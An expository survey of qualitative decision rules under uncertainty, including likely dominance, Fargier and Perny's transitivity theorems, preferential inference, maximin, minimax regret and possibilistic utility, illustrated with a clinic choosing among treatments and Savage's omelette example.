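Each act does better than the next with probability 2/3, so likely dominance ranks q above r, r above t, and t above q. When all three acts are available, it ranks each one below another.

The cycle is a problem for anyone who uses the rule to replace a baseline. Suppose a clinic's baseline is r. The rule approves replacing r with q, then q with t, then t with r. If each change costs a little, the clinic pays three times and ends up back at r, which is a money pump. Small costs do not change the rule's verdicts, because x with a small cost attached is still better than y.

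Requiring a higher probability that the new option does better would not help much. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and ten ranked outcomes, and one act gives the best outcome in state 1, the second best in state 2, and so on. Shifting each outcome to the previous state, and the outcome in state 1 to state 10, gives an act that is worse than the original in nine of the ten states. Each further shift gives an act that is worse than the one before it in nine states, yet the tenth shift restores the original act. A clinic that required an 85% probability that a new policy would do better could still make a series of changes that returned it to its original policy.

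In each cycle, all the acts offer the same chances of the same outcomes. If we make every outcome of r very slightly better, r offers better chances than q at every level, so it stochastically dominates q. But likely dominance still ranks q above r, because q still has the better outcome in states 1 and 2.

Cycles can occur even when the acts differ in their chances of each outcome. Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states and numerical utilities, in which each of three acts beats one of the others with probability 5/9. One act has an expected utility of about −1.1, yet it beats an act with an expected utility of about 8.9.

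If we treat each state as a voter who ranks the acts by their outcomes in that state, and whose weight is the state's probability, then likely dominance is weighted majority rule. The cycle is then Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer q to r, r to t and t to q even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Fargier and Perny point out that ordinal invariance resembles an independence condition in social choice theory, under which the group's preference between two candidates depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Kenneth Arrow used such a condition in his impossibility theorem about voting rules. Arrow considered many possible elections, whereas here a single decision maker has preferences over all the imaginary acts, which include acts with every possible combination of rankings.

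Whether a cycle appears depends on the probabilities. In the clinic example, with A, B and C as x, y and z, q is treatment f, and several sets of probabilities fit the doctors' ranking of the three states. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the cycle remains. If they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, q beats r and r beats t, but q and t tie, so even quasi-transitivity fails. If they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, q also beats t, so the acts are ranked q, r, t. Here s1 is more probable than the other two states together, and ruling out cycles in general restricts beliefs in a similar way.

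Cycles can also count in the rule's favor if the aim is to describe how people choose. Fargier and Perny note that ordinary models, which give each act its own value, cannot produce cyclic preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot trace a version of the rule for known probabilities to a suggestion by Weaver in 1953, which Lopes analysed in 1981. They also cite experiments by Blavatskyy that support it. But evidence that people choose this way gives a clinic that wants advice little reason to use the rule.

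### Preference differences

Ordinal invariance is so specific to likely dominance that it does little to explain how the rule differs from expected utility. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore build a general model that contains both. In their model, the decision maker compares f and g in three stages:

1. In each state s, she assigns a number d(f(s), g(s)) to the difference between the two outcomes. Reversing the outcomes reverses the sign, so d(x,y) = −d(y,x).
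2. She combines these numbers with a function Φ that never falls when one of them rises, and that is not negative when all of them are zero.
3. She regards f as at least as good as g if and only if the result is at least zero.

For expected utility, d(x,y) is u(x) − u(y), and Φ is the sum of the differences weighted by probability. For likely dominance with the same probabilities, Φ can stay the same, but d takes only the values +1, 0 and −1. This is how the two rules compare the clinic's alternatives with b:

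| Act | Utility differences | Weighted sum | Likely dominance differences | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.15 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| k | +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 | 0.15 | +1, −1, +1 | 0.5 |
| g | +0.3, +0.3, −0.4 | 0.125 | +1, +1, −1 | 0.5 |

Bouyssou and Pirlot define comparisons of differences using only preferences, not numbers. Suppose one act is weakly preferred to another, and in some state the first gives x′ and the second gives y′. The difference between x and y is at least as large as the difference between x′ and y′ if, for every such pair of acts and every such state, the first act is still weakly preferred after x replaces x′ and y replaces y′ in that state.

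If there are finitely many outcomes, reflexivity and two further conditions characterise the general model. The first requires that any two differences between outcomes be comparable, with the same result in every state. The second requires that reversing two differences also reverses their order. To get likely dominance, Bouyssou and Pirlot add two conditions that leave at most three classes of difference: positive, null and negative. Under these conditions, if a move from a slow recovery to a full one counts for more than the reverse move, it must count as much as any other improvement, including a move from a serious complication to a full recovery.

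Likely dominance and expected utility both satisfy the sure-thing principle, as do all preferences in the general model. They differ in how finely they compare differences between outcomes.

The model also covers more cautious forms of likely dominance. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, with four equally likely states, one act is strictly better than another only if the probability that it does better exceeds the probability that it does worse by more than 1/4. A clinic could use such a margin to protect its baseline, but then a treatment that was better in one state and equal in the other three would not count as an improvement, even though it dominates the baseline state by state.

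### The size of losses

The main objection to likely dominance is that it ignores how much is at stake in each state. With the clinic's probabilities, expected utility ranks g above b only if the drop from lasting symptoms to a serious complication is less than three times the step from a slow recovery to a full one. Likely dominance ranks g above b however large the drop is, even if D were death.

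Dubois and colleagues illustrate the objection to their own rule with an example from Savage. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from best (1) to worst (6).

| Act | The egg is fresh | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (1) | Nothing to eat (6) |
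| Break it into a cup | Six-egg omelette, cup to wash (2) | Five-egg omelette, cup to wash (4) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (5) | Five-egg omelette (3) |

Under the rule, the cook breaks the egg into the bowl if she thinks it even slightly more likely to be fresh than rotten, and throws it away if she thinks it even slightly more likely to be rotten. If the two are equally likely, she is indifferent between all three acts. The rule never selects the cup alone, though most cooks would use it when in doubt. Dubois and colleagues conclude that she would often go hungry and throw away a lot of good eggs. In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, a survey of such methods, Dubois and Fargier list excessive boldness as a typical fault, along with indecision and coarse scales.

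A defender of the rule can reply that a ranking only puts outcomes in order. The cook has said that an empty plate is worse than a dirty cup, but not how much worse. If she dreads going hungry, her ranking leaves that out, and she should add it and use a theory that accounts for strength of preference.

The reply is right about sizes, but it does not justify choosing g. A clinic that does not know how bad the complication is might reasonably leave g and b unranked, as they are under state-by-state dominance. Under ordinal invariance it cannot do this, because it would rather bet on "s1 or s2" than on s3, and the representation theorem then implies that it prefers g. To leave the treatments unranked, the clinic would have to claim that it could not compare the bets either.

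The rule also ignores some of the information in a ranking. The clinic ranks D as the worst outcome, and a rule can take account of this without any numbers. Fargier and Perny suggest keeping the ordinal part of their axiom and dropping the requirement to look only at the two acts being compared. One of their proposals compares acts by how likely each is to do at least as well as a fixed reference. Suppose the clinic takes lasting symptoms as its reference. Treatments b, f and k are certain to do at least that well, while g does so only in s1 and s2, so the clinic prefers b to g. If likelihood is transitive, so are these preferences, and cycles cannot arise. But the preference between two treatments now depends on the reference. If the clinic chooses full recovery instead, the same rule ranks g above b.

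## What transitive preferences require of beliefs

Likely dominance can produce a cycle when the clinic's three variants have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but not when they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Fargier and Perny showed that a decision maker's strict preferences can be transitive over every possible set of acts only if she treats some states as negligible next to others.

Three acts show why.

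| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | A | B | B |
| h2 | B | A | B |
| h3 | C | A | A |

Suppose the doctors think s1 is more likely than s2 and more likely than s3. Act h1 is better than h2 in s1 and worse in s2, so likely dominance ranks h1 above h2. It also ranks h2 above h3, because h2 is better than h3 in s1 and worse in s3. If strict preference is transitive, h1 must rank above h3. But h1 is better than h3 only in s1 and worse in both other states, so the doctors must also think s1 is more likely than s2 and s3 together.

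Dubois and colleagues prove in general that if an event E overlaps neither F nor G and is more likely than each of them, it must be more likely than "F or G". Ordinary probabilities don't work like this. If E has probability 0.4, and F and G have probability 0.3 each and don't overlap, then E is more likely than either one but less likely than "F or G", which has probability 0.6.

The argument needs at least three ranked outcomes. If the clinic distinguished only success from failure, likely dominance would favor the treatment with the better chance of success, and this preference is transitive whatever the probabilities.

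### Decisive events and vetoes

Fargier and Perny's general theorem uses three definitions:

- An event E is decisive if, whenever f is better than g in every state in E, the decision maker strictly prefers f to g, whatever the two acts give elsewhere.
- A state s is a vetoer if she never strictly prefers g to f when f is better than g in s.
- An event is predominant if it is decisive and every state in it is a vetoer.

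The theorem assumes P3, ordinal invariance, and preferences that are reflexive and quasi-transitive. It also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and that there are at least three outcomes x, y and z, with x better than y and y better than z. Under these conditions there is exactly one predominant event, O. Any event that contains all of O is more likely than any event that does not overlap it, and an event that contains even one state in O is never less likely than an event that does not overlap it.

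If f is better than g in every state in O, she strictly prefers f. If f is better in one state in O and g is better in another, she strictly prefers neither. If f is better in some states in O and ties with g in the others, she cannot strictly prefer g, but the theorem does not determine whether she strictly prefers f.

In the clinic, the doctors rank s1 above s2 and s3, so O contains only s1. A clinic that meets the conditions must therefore prefer (A,D,D) to (B,A,A). It accepts serious complications instead of a full recovery in the other two variants to get a full recovery instead of a slow one in s1.

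The proof links acts into chains, as in the table above.

1. If E is more likely than its complement, E is decisive. Let f, g and h give x, y and z respectively on E. Outside E, let g give x, and let f and h give y or z in any pattern. Then f beats g because f does better exactly on E, and g beats h because it does better everywhere. So f beats h, although f and h could stand in any order outside E. By ordinal invariance, the same holds for any two acts with the first better on E.
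2. If E and F are decisive, so is their overlap. With three outcomes, we can choose acts so that f is better than g on E, g is better than h on F, and h is better than f everywhere outside the overlap. Then f beats g and g beats h, so f beats h. By step 1, the overlap is decisive. It cannot be empty, because h would then be better than f in every state.
3. There are finitely many events, so the overlap of all the decisive events is itself decisive. This is O.
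4. Every state in O is a vetoer. Suppose g beats f even though f is better in some state s in O. By quasi-transitivity and strict dominance, g would still win if we improved it wherever the two acts tied. By step 1, the event in which the improved g does better is decisive. But this event leaves out s, and every decisive event contains all of O.

There cannot be two predominant events. If there were, one would contain a state outside the other, and because that state has a veto, the other event could not be decisive.

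### From total ignorance to a single state

Under total ignorance, when no state is more likely than another, O contains every state. Likely dominance then reduces to state-by-state dominance, so an option that is worse in any one state cannot be preferred. The clinic could still replace b with f, but it would have no strict preference between b and k or between b and g.

At the other extreme, O contains one state. Whenever the two acts differ in that state, the decision maker ranks them by their outcomes in it alone, much as if she were certain that it was the actual state.

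When two acts tie throughout O, the same analysis applies to the remaining states. Fargier and Perny show that the states divide into a hierarchy of events, each predominant among the states outside the events above it.

These results closely match theorems about voting, with states as voters. In social choice theory, a rule is oligarchic if a group of voters can impose any preference they share and each member can block any preference they oppose. O is such a group. If the collective ranking must also be complete and fully transitive, as in Arrow's theorem, the group has only one member, a dictator. A dictator is unfair to the other voters in an election, but states have no interests to protect, so a "dictatorial" state is objectionable only if the decision maker does not believe that it outweighs all the others.

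### Full transitivity

Quasi-transitivity still allows indifference to be intransitive. Suppose s2 and s3 are equally plausible, and compare the treatments f = (A,B,C), k = (A,C,B) and (A,B,D), which all tie in s1. If the clinic's preferences are complete, it is indifferent between f and k, since each is better in one of two equally plausible states. It is indifferent between k and (A,B,D) for the same reason. But f dominates (A,B,D), so the clinic is not indifferent between those two.

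If indifference has to be transitive as well, no two states that matter can be equally plausible. Fargier and Perny's second theorem shows that complete and fully transitive preferences, with the other conditions unchanged, must be lexicographic. This means the decision maker prefers whichever of two acts is better in the most likely state where they differ. The clinic's doctors think s2 and s3 are equally likely, so they cannot meet this condition without changing that belief.

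Even quasi-transitivity restricts preferences among outcomes. Take the doctor who ignores a difference of one day in recovery time but cares about two, and give her two states that both matter:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 days | 11 days |
| Second | 12 days | 10 days |
| Third | 11 days | 12 days |

Suppose the first of three acts is better than the second in state 1 and equal to it in state 2, and the second is better than the third in state 2 and equal to it in state 1. If the first and third are equal in both states, strict preference among the acts is not transitive. Dubois and colleagues use an example of this form to show that indifference between outcomes must be transitive, even though their theory lets indifference between acts be intransitive.

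### Big-stepped probabilities and possibility orderings

Some probabilities do fit the lexicographic rule, such as Fargier and Perny's example of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first state is more probable than the other two combined (0.6 to 0.4), and the second is more probable than the third. Researchers call probabilities big-stepped when each state is more probable than all the less probable states combined.

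The most likely state must have more than half of the total probability, the next must have more than half of what remains, and so on. With ten states, the least likely one must therefore have a probability below 1 in 512.

If only strict preference has to be transitive, the two least likely states may tie, as in 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. No other states with positive probability can tie. For example, if two states tie at 0.4 and a third has 0.2, the third combined with either of the tied states outweighs the other, so neither tied state has a veto.

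Possibility orderings allow many more ties. In a possibility ordering, an event is as plausible as its most plausible state, so a hundred rare variants are together only as plausible as the least rare one. Dubois and colleagues apply likely dominance to these orderings after setting aside the states in which the two acts do equally well.

Strict preference is then transitive. Suppose f beats g and g beats h. In each comparison, find the most plausible state in which the winner does better, and let m be the higher of the two plausibility levels. In every state at level m or above, f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h. In at least one state at level m, f is strictly better than g or g is strictly better than h, so f is strictly better than h there. h can be better than f only at levels below m, so f beats h. Dubois and colleagues prove the same result by dividing the states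 into 13 groups, one for each way of ranking three acts with ties allowed.

A later paper by Dubois and colleagues shows that if postulates of unanimity and anonymity are added, the decision maker must measure likelihood by necessity. This is an ordinal measure that rates an event as more certain the less plausible its complement is.

### Default reasoning

AI researchers already knew beliefs of this kind from work on nonmonotonic logic. Adding a premise often cancels a conclusion in everyday reasoning, though it never does in ordinary logic. If you hear that an animal is a bird, you conclude that it flies, but you withdraw that conclusion if you then hear that it is a penguin.

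"If E, normally F" can mean that "E and F" is more plausible than "E and not F". For example, a bird that flies is more plausible than one that doesn't, but a penguin that flies is less plausible than one that doesn't. The rules that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proposed for such statements in 1990 are known as preferential inference or system P.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | no premises | if E, normally E |
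| Right weakening | if E, normally F; F implies G | if E, normally G |
| And | if E, normally F; if E, normally G | if E, normally both F and G |
| Or | if E, normally G; if F, normally G | if E or F, normally G |
| Cautious monotony | if E, normally F; if E, normally G | if E and F, normally G |
| Cut | if E, normally F; if E and F, normally G | if E, normally G |

The And rule follows from transitive preference. Take three acts that tie outside E and give these outcomes within it:

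| Act | F and G | F only | G only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | y | z | z |
| g | y | z | x | y |
| h | z | x | y | x |

Within E, f is better than g exactly when F holds, and g is better than h exactly when G holds. If F and G each normally hold given E, then f beats g and g beats h, so by transitivity f beats h. But f is better than h only when F and G both hold, so given E, "F and G" must be more plausible than its negation.

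The And rule fails if "normally" means "more likely than not". With three equally likely states, "not s1", "not s2" and "not s3" each have probability 2/3, so each normally holds. The And rule would then imply that normally none of the three states is actual. The same probabilities produced the cycle of three acts.

Dubois and colleagues also derive the Or rule, and Reflexivity for events that are not null. They derive the other three by adding a unanimity axiom: if you weakly prefer f to g given E, and are indifferent between them given that E does not occur, you weakly prefer f overall. The resulting beliefs correspond to a family of possibility orderings, and "if E, normally F" holds when every ordering in the family supports it. To get a single ordering, they add rational monotony, which lets you keep a conclusion after learning G unless G was abnormal given E.

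*Qualitative decision theory* (2002), by Dubois, Fargier, Prade and Perny, presents this as a way to ground preferential inference in the theory of choice. But this justification is only as strong as the case for ordinal invariance. Someone who cares about the sizes of gains and losses can have transitive preferences with ordinary probabilities, so they don't need the And rule.

### Acting on plain beliefs

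People often make decisions from what they simply believe, without probabilities. In *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* (2013), Hanti Lin gives the example of someone who believes that the grocery store is open today and will be closed tomorrow, and therefore goes today. His rules for such reasoning are:

- Prefer f to g if you believe that f will turn out better. Also prefer f if you are not sure that they will turn out equally well, and you believe that if they differ, f will be better.
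- Be indifferent only if you are sure that they will turn out equally well.

The conditional belief matters for the clinic's choice between f and b, which differ only in s1. To prefer f, the clinic only has to believe that if the two treatments have different outcomes, f's will be better. It need not believe that the patient has s1.

Lin proves that, if the outcomes are varied enough, preferences fit these rules with consistent beliefs that obey system P exactly when they satisfy four axioms: reflexivity, transitivity, a dominance condition and a condition that follows from ordinal invariance. These preferences are fully transitive but do not have to be lexicographic, because they can be incomplete. Lin would treat f and k as incomparable, not as equally good, so f can beat (A,B,D) without violating transitivity. Where the rules leave two acts incomparable, he suggests using a finer method,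 such as expected utility, or picking either act arbitrarily to save effort.

Lin also works out when the rules agree with expected utility. Let Δ be the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes, and δ the smallest difference between two that are not equally good. Choosing f over g gains at least δ wherever f is better and loses at most Δ wherever it is worse. So f has the higher expected utility if, given that the two acts differ, the probability that f is better exceeds

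Δ / (Δ + δ).

For the rules never to conflict with expected utility, every conditional belief must pass this threshold, unless its condition has zero probability. You must also be sure of every event with probability 1 and no others, and the utilities must be consistent with your ranking of outcomes.

With the clinic's utilities, Δ is 1 and δ is 0.3, so the threshold is about 77%. Treatment g is better than b with probability 75%, which is slightly too low for the clinic to believe that g will do better. If the four outcomes had utilities 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, the threshold would be about 99%.

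System P can require the clinic to believe fewer claims than the threshold permits. If five states are equally likely, each has an 80% chance of not being actual, which passes the threshold. But if the clinic believed all five of these claims, it would have to conclude by the And rule that no state is actual.

Lin's condition deals with rashness by requiring more confidence when more is at stake. A ranking alone does not give the ratio of Δ to δ, but a rough bound is enough. If the clinic could say that no loss is more than ten times the smallest gain, a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, would be safe.

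### Indecision and rashness

Dubois and colleagues conclude that their own rule is either barely decisive or very risky, and the 2002 paper likewise describes such rules as sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident. When the states are fully ranked by plausibility, the decision maker always assumes that the world is in its most normal state, and never chooses an act because it is cautious.

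Fargier and Perny's theorem shows why it is hard to avoid both faults. For two random acts without ties, the same act is better in all m states in O with probability 2¹⁻ᵐ, by the same calculation as for state-by-state dominance. Shrinking O settles more choices, but the decision maker then ignores more of what might happen.

For a clinic protecting a baseline, indecision is the less serious fault because it leaves the current treatment in use. The clinic could therefore keep O large and require a new treatment to do at least as well in every state it takes seriously. But likelihood alone determines which states are in O. If a new treatment is fatal in some rare variant, those deaths can't block its adoption unless the clinic treats that variant as no less plausible than the common ones.

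### Ways out

Fargier and Perny consider several ways to relax their conditions. Letting the ranking of outcomes vary from state to state does not help, because the separate rankings still have to be combined. Requiring transitivity only among feasible acts does not help either, if the feasible acts include every way of assigning three ranked outcomes to three states that matter. Most real menus are much smaller. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the preferences among b, f, k and g on the clinic's menu are transitive, since the only strict preferences are for f, k and g over b.

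Acyclicity, the condition that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point, is weaker than quasi-transitivity. It still ensures that every finite menu contains an act that no other act on the menu is strictly preferred to. The clinic's probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy acyclicity but violate quasi-transitivity.

But Fargier and Perny report that acyclicity still gives some state an absolute veto. In the clinic, that state is s1, because the other two variants together are no more likely than s1. The clinic could never strictly prefer (C,A,A) to (B,D,D), even though (C,A,A) is only one step worse in s1 and replaces a serious complication with a full recovery in the other two variants. The clinic would therefore keep (B,D,D) if that were the baseline.

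Their remaining suggestion is to give up ordinal invariance and use a fixed reference, as in the earlier comparison with lasting symptoms. The reference can be any act h, so the standard can differ from state to state. A second version of the rule prefers the act that is less likely to do no better than h. Depending on the version:

f is at least as good as g if [f ≥ h] ≿_L [g ≥ h], or

f is at least as good as g if [h ≥ g] ≿_L [h ≥ f].

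Both versions are transitive with ordinary probabilities. An obvious reference for the clinic is its baseline, b.

| Treatment | Probability of doing at least as well as b | Probability of doing no better than b |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 1 |
| f | 1 | 0.5 |
| k | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| g | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Neither version is much use alone. The first can never rank anything above b, because b is certain to do as well as itself. The second ranks a treatment above b if it ever improves on b, however often it does worse. The clinic could require a replacement to tie with b on the first version and beat it on the second. Only f qualifies, and in general this test is equivalent to state-by-state dominance, ignoring null events. To go beyond dominance, the clinic needs a reference other than its baseline, or several references at once. Using every constant act as a reference gives a qualitative form of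 stochastic dominance.

Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing sets of outcomes instead of sets of states. They group outcomes by which act is more likely to produce them. Treatment g is more likely than b to produce A and D, and b is more likely to produce B and C. A pessimist compares the worst outcome in each set, D against C, and keeps b. An optimist compares the best, A against B, and chooses g. This method accounts for attitudes to risk without putting likelihood and preference on a common scale, but Dubois and colleagues only sketch it and leave its properties for later work.

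## Complete rankings: maximin, regret and possibilistic utility

A decision maker who scores each act and prefers the higher score can compare any two acts, and her preferences never form a cycle. Expected utility is one such score, and several other rules score acts without probabilities. These other rules tend either to ignore most of an act's possible outcomes or to need information that a ranking of outcomes does not contain. Some of them do not rank treatment f above the clinic's baseline b, even though f dominates b.

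### Maximin

Maximin ranks acts by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of b, f and k is lasting symptoms (C), and the worst outcome of g is a serious complication (D). So the clinic is indifferent among b, f and k, and prefers all three to g.

Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, and it is far more cautious than likely dominance. Savage's cook never used the cup to test the sixth egg under likely dominance, but under maximin she always uses it, even if she is almost certain that the egg is fresh. This is because the worst outcome of using the cup is a five-egg omelette and a cup to wash, while the other acts could waste an egg or leave her with nothing to eat.

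Brafman and Tennenholtz give a condition under which any complete and transitive ranking of acts is a maximin ranking. The condition is that if an act has a better outcome in one state than in another, lowering the better outcome to match the worse one leaves the act exactly as good as before. In the clinic, f = (A,B,C) must be as good as (C,B,C), which must be as good as (C,C,C), and the same goes for b and k. Accepting the condition therefore means accepting that a full recovery in s1 adds no value when lasting symptoms are possible in s3.

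Maximin also violates the sure-thing principle. It ranks (A,A,C) and (B,B,C) equally, but if we change the shared outcome in s3 from C to A, it ranks (A,A,A) above (B,B,A).

### Regret and competitive ratio

Minimax regret compares each act with the best that the clinic could have done in the same state. The regret of act a in state s is

R(a, s) = [max over available acts a′ of u(a′(s))] − u(a(s)),

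and the rule chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. (Regret measured against the baseline alone is a different quantity.) With the clinic's utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the regrets are:

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| f | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| k | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Here g comes last. If the four outcomes instead had utilities 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, their ranking would be the same, but g would come first because its largest regret would be 0.3, compared with 0.7 for b and f and 0.8 for k. Minimax regret therefore requires the sizes of the differences between outcomes.

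The ranking also depends on the menu. If the clinic can choose only between b and f, then f has no regret in any state and the rule selects it. Adding g makes b and f tie with a largest regret of 0.3, because both fall short of g by 0.3 in s2. However, g itself ranks last, with a largest regret of 0.4.

The competitive ratio replaces the difference with a quotient. It divides the best available value in each state by the act's value, and the preferred act is the one whose largest quotient is smallest. Computer scientists use it to judge online algorithms, which must act before they have received all of their input. If the ratio is 2, the algorithm always does at least half as well as one that had the whole input in advance.

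The competitive ratio requires all values to be positive, so the clinic would have to raise its zero for a serious complication, and the ranking depends on how much it adds. With the earlier utilities of 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, adding 0.1 to each makes the largest quotient 4 for g and 2.75 for b and f. Adding 1 to each makes it 1.3 for g and about 1.54 for b and f, so g goes from last to first. Adding a constant would not change any regret. The competitive ratio thus needs a meaningful zero as well as meaningful differences.

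### Which policies these rules can produce

Brafman and Tennenholtz study the three rules by starting with a policy, which chooses an action for each set of states that the agent might be unable to rule out. They ask when someone could describe the policy as maximin by assigning a suitable value to each pair of an action and a state. Because the values depend on the action as well as the state, the same outcome can have different values under different actions.

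With two actions and no ties, a policy has a maximin representation exactly when it is closed under unions. A policy is closed under unions if, whenever it chooses the same action for two sets of states, it also chooses that action for the two sets combined.

In their example, Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows it is Swiss or French. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it when it could come from any of the three countries, and by the same reasoning from any of six. To describe this as maximin, we have to treat missing a Swiss bar as the worst outcome for him.

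When the two sets do not overlap, the condition resembles the sure-thing principle and is hard to object to. Extending it to overlapping sets adds the assumption that duplicating a state makes no difference, so if two states give the same outcomes under every action, the agent can drop one without changing any choice. That assumption suits someone who knows nothing about how likely the states are, but not the clinic's doctors, who think s1 is more likely than s2.

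With three or more actions, maximin also requires an agent's dislikes to be transitive. Suppose someone prefers skiing to walking in snow, and walking to skiing in rain. If she walks when she does not know whether it will snow or rain, she must dislike skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. Suppose the same test shows that she dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain. By transitivity, she must also dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. So if she prefers walking when it is warm and jogging when it snows, she must walk when she does not know whether it will be warm or snowy. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this condition closure under chains and attribute maximin's focus on the worst case to it. A parallel condition on what the agent likes most would lead to maximax, which ranks acts by their best outcomes.

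They also prove that if a policy has a maximin, minimax regret or competitive ratio representation, it has all three. Logarithms link regret and competitive ratio by turning quotients into differences. One can convert maximin values to regrets by reversing their signs so that they measure how bad each action is, shifting them so that they are all positive, and then setting the value of the best action in each state to zero. The resulting regrets lead to the same choices.

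This equivalence holds for policies that always choose a single action, but the rules can differ when there are ties. If the only two available actions are equally terrible in some state, maximin treats them as equal whenever that state is possible. Regret ignores the state, because neither action could have avoided the harm.

The theorem also concerns which behavior each rule can describe, and the values have to change from one description to the next. A clinic that has already fixed its values gets different advice from different rules. Maximin ranks k level with f, while regret ranks k below f. Brafman and Tennenholtz make a related point in reply to critics who produce tables of numbers in which maximin looks foolish. They argue that a utility means nothing apart from a decision rule, so if the numbers are values attributed to a maximin agent, her choice is no longer strange. This is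 a fair defense of maximin as a model of an agent, but it is less useful to a clinic that wants advice and already has its own reasons for ranking a full recovery above a slow one.

### Looking only at the most plausible states

Maximin gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. An obvious fix is to consider only the most plausible states. In 1994, Boutilier, and separately Tan and Pearl, published work on combining statements about what is normal or likely with statements about what an agent prefers. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a common approach in this research, in which an agent sorts the possible states into levels of plausibility and considers only the most plausible level when deciding. Their own version applies maximin to those states.

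In the clinic example, the top level contains only s1, where f, k and g all give a full recovery and b gives a slow one. The rule therefore ranks f above b, as dominance requires. But it also ranks f equal to (A,D,D), even though (A,D,D) leads to a serious complication in both of the other variants. If the doctors thought all three variants equally plausible, the rule would become ordinary maximin, and f would tie with b.

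If values belong to pairs of an action and a state, this repair allows no new policies. Ordinary maximin gives the same choices if we add a large enough amount to every value in the less plausible states, so that the worst value never occurs there. The repair does make a difference if values belong to outcomes. Ordinary maximin ranks an act the same however we rearrange its outcomes among the states, but the restricted version is sure to do so only if we move outcomes between equally plausible states.

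### Possibilistic utility

Possibilistic utility takes every state into account but lets an implausible state matter less. Each state s has a degree of plausibility π(s) between 0 and 1, and at least one state has degree 1. These degrees are not probabilities and do not add up to 1, but they give a possibility ordering of events. The theory has a pessimistic and an optimistic version:

U⁻(f) = min over s of max(1 − π(s), u(f(s)))

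U⁺(f) = max over s of min(π(s), u(f(s)))

The pessimistic score is at least t if every state with plausibility above 1 − t has an outcome worth at least t. A bad outcome therefore lowers the score only if the state that leads to it is plausible enough. The optimistic score is at least t if some state has plausibility at least t and an outcome worth at least t. When every state has plausibility 1, the pessimistic rule is maximin and the optimistic rule is maximax.

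Suppose the clinic's doctors give s1 degree 1 and give s2 and s3 the same lower degree λ. For b, the pessimistic calculation with λ = 0.5 takes the smallest of max(0, 0.7), max(0.5, 0.7) and max(0.5, 0.4), which is 0.5. Here are the pessimistic scores for three values of λ:

| λ | b | f | k | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

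All three values of λ represent the same opinion, that s1 is more plausible than s2 and s3, which are equally plausible. But the clinic prefers b to g at 0.8, is indifferent at 0.5 and prefers g to b at 0.2. Its preference depends on where 1 − λ falls among the utilities, so the rule relies on commensurability between plausibility and utility. The clinic prefers g if 1 − λ is above 0.7 (the utility of a slow recovery), prefers b if it is below 0.4 (lasting symptoms), and is indifferent in between.

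The scores can also tie when one act dominates the other. Treatment f beats b only when λ is below 0.3, and otherwise they tie. Even an act that does better in every state can tie with the worse one. With λ = 0.5, for example, f = (A,B,C) and (B,C,D) both score 0.5. Ordinary maximin would rank f higher because its worst outcome is better. A possibilistic score never ranks a dominating act below the act it dominates, but a clinic that keeps its baseline when scores tie would often reject a safe improvement.

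The optimistic rule ranks f above b for every λ, with scores of 1 and 0.7. But it also gives a score of 1 to k, g and even (A,D,D), since they all have the best outcome in the most plausible state.

Possibilistic utility handles the omelette problem better than likely dominance did. Suppose the six outcomes have evenly spaced utilities from 1 down to 0. Under the pessimistic rule, the cook breaks the egg into the bowl if the plausibility of a rotten egg is below 0.2, and throws the egg away if the plausibility of a fresh one is below 0.6. If both are fully plausible, she uses the cup.

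### Axioms for pessimists and optimists

*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2001) justifies both rules in Savage's style. It starts with a complete ranking of acts and gives conditions under which the ranking must come from a possibility distribution and a utility function, with a pessimistic or an optimistic attitude. The possibility and utility scales only have to be bounded and linearly ordered.

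Under the pessimistic rule, an act that gives the worse of two acts' outcomes in each state always scores the same as the lower-scoring of the two. Expected utility does not have this property. For f and k, that act is (A,C,C), so the clinic must rank it level with f and k, even though both dominate it.

Dubois and Prade, working with Godo and Zapico, also gave axioms for lotteries, which specify how plausible each outcome is without mentioning states. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, set out the pessimistic axioms as follows:

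- **Order.** Preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If every outcome is at least as plausible in one lottery as in another, the first lottery is no better than the second.
- **Substitutability.** Replacing part of a compound lottery with something equally good leaves the whole equally good.
- **Continuity.** Every lottery is as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes in which the best outcome is fully plausible.

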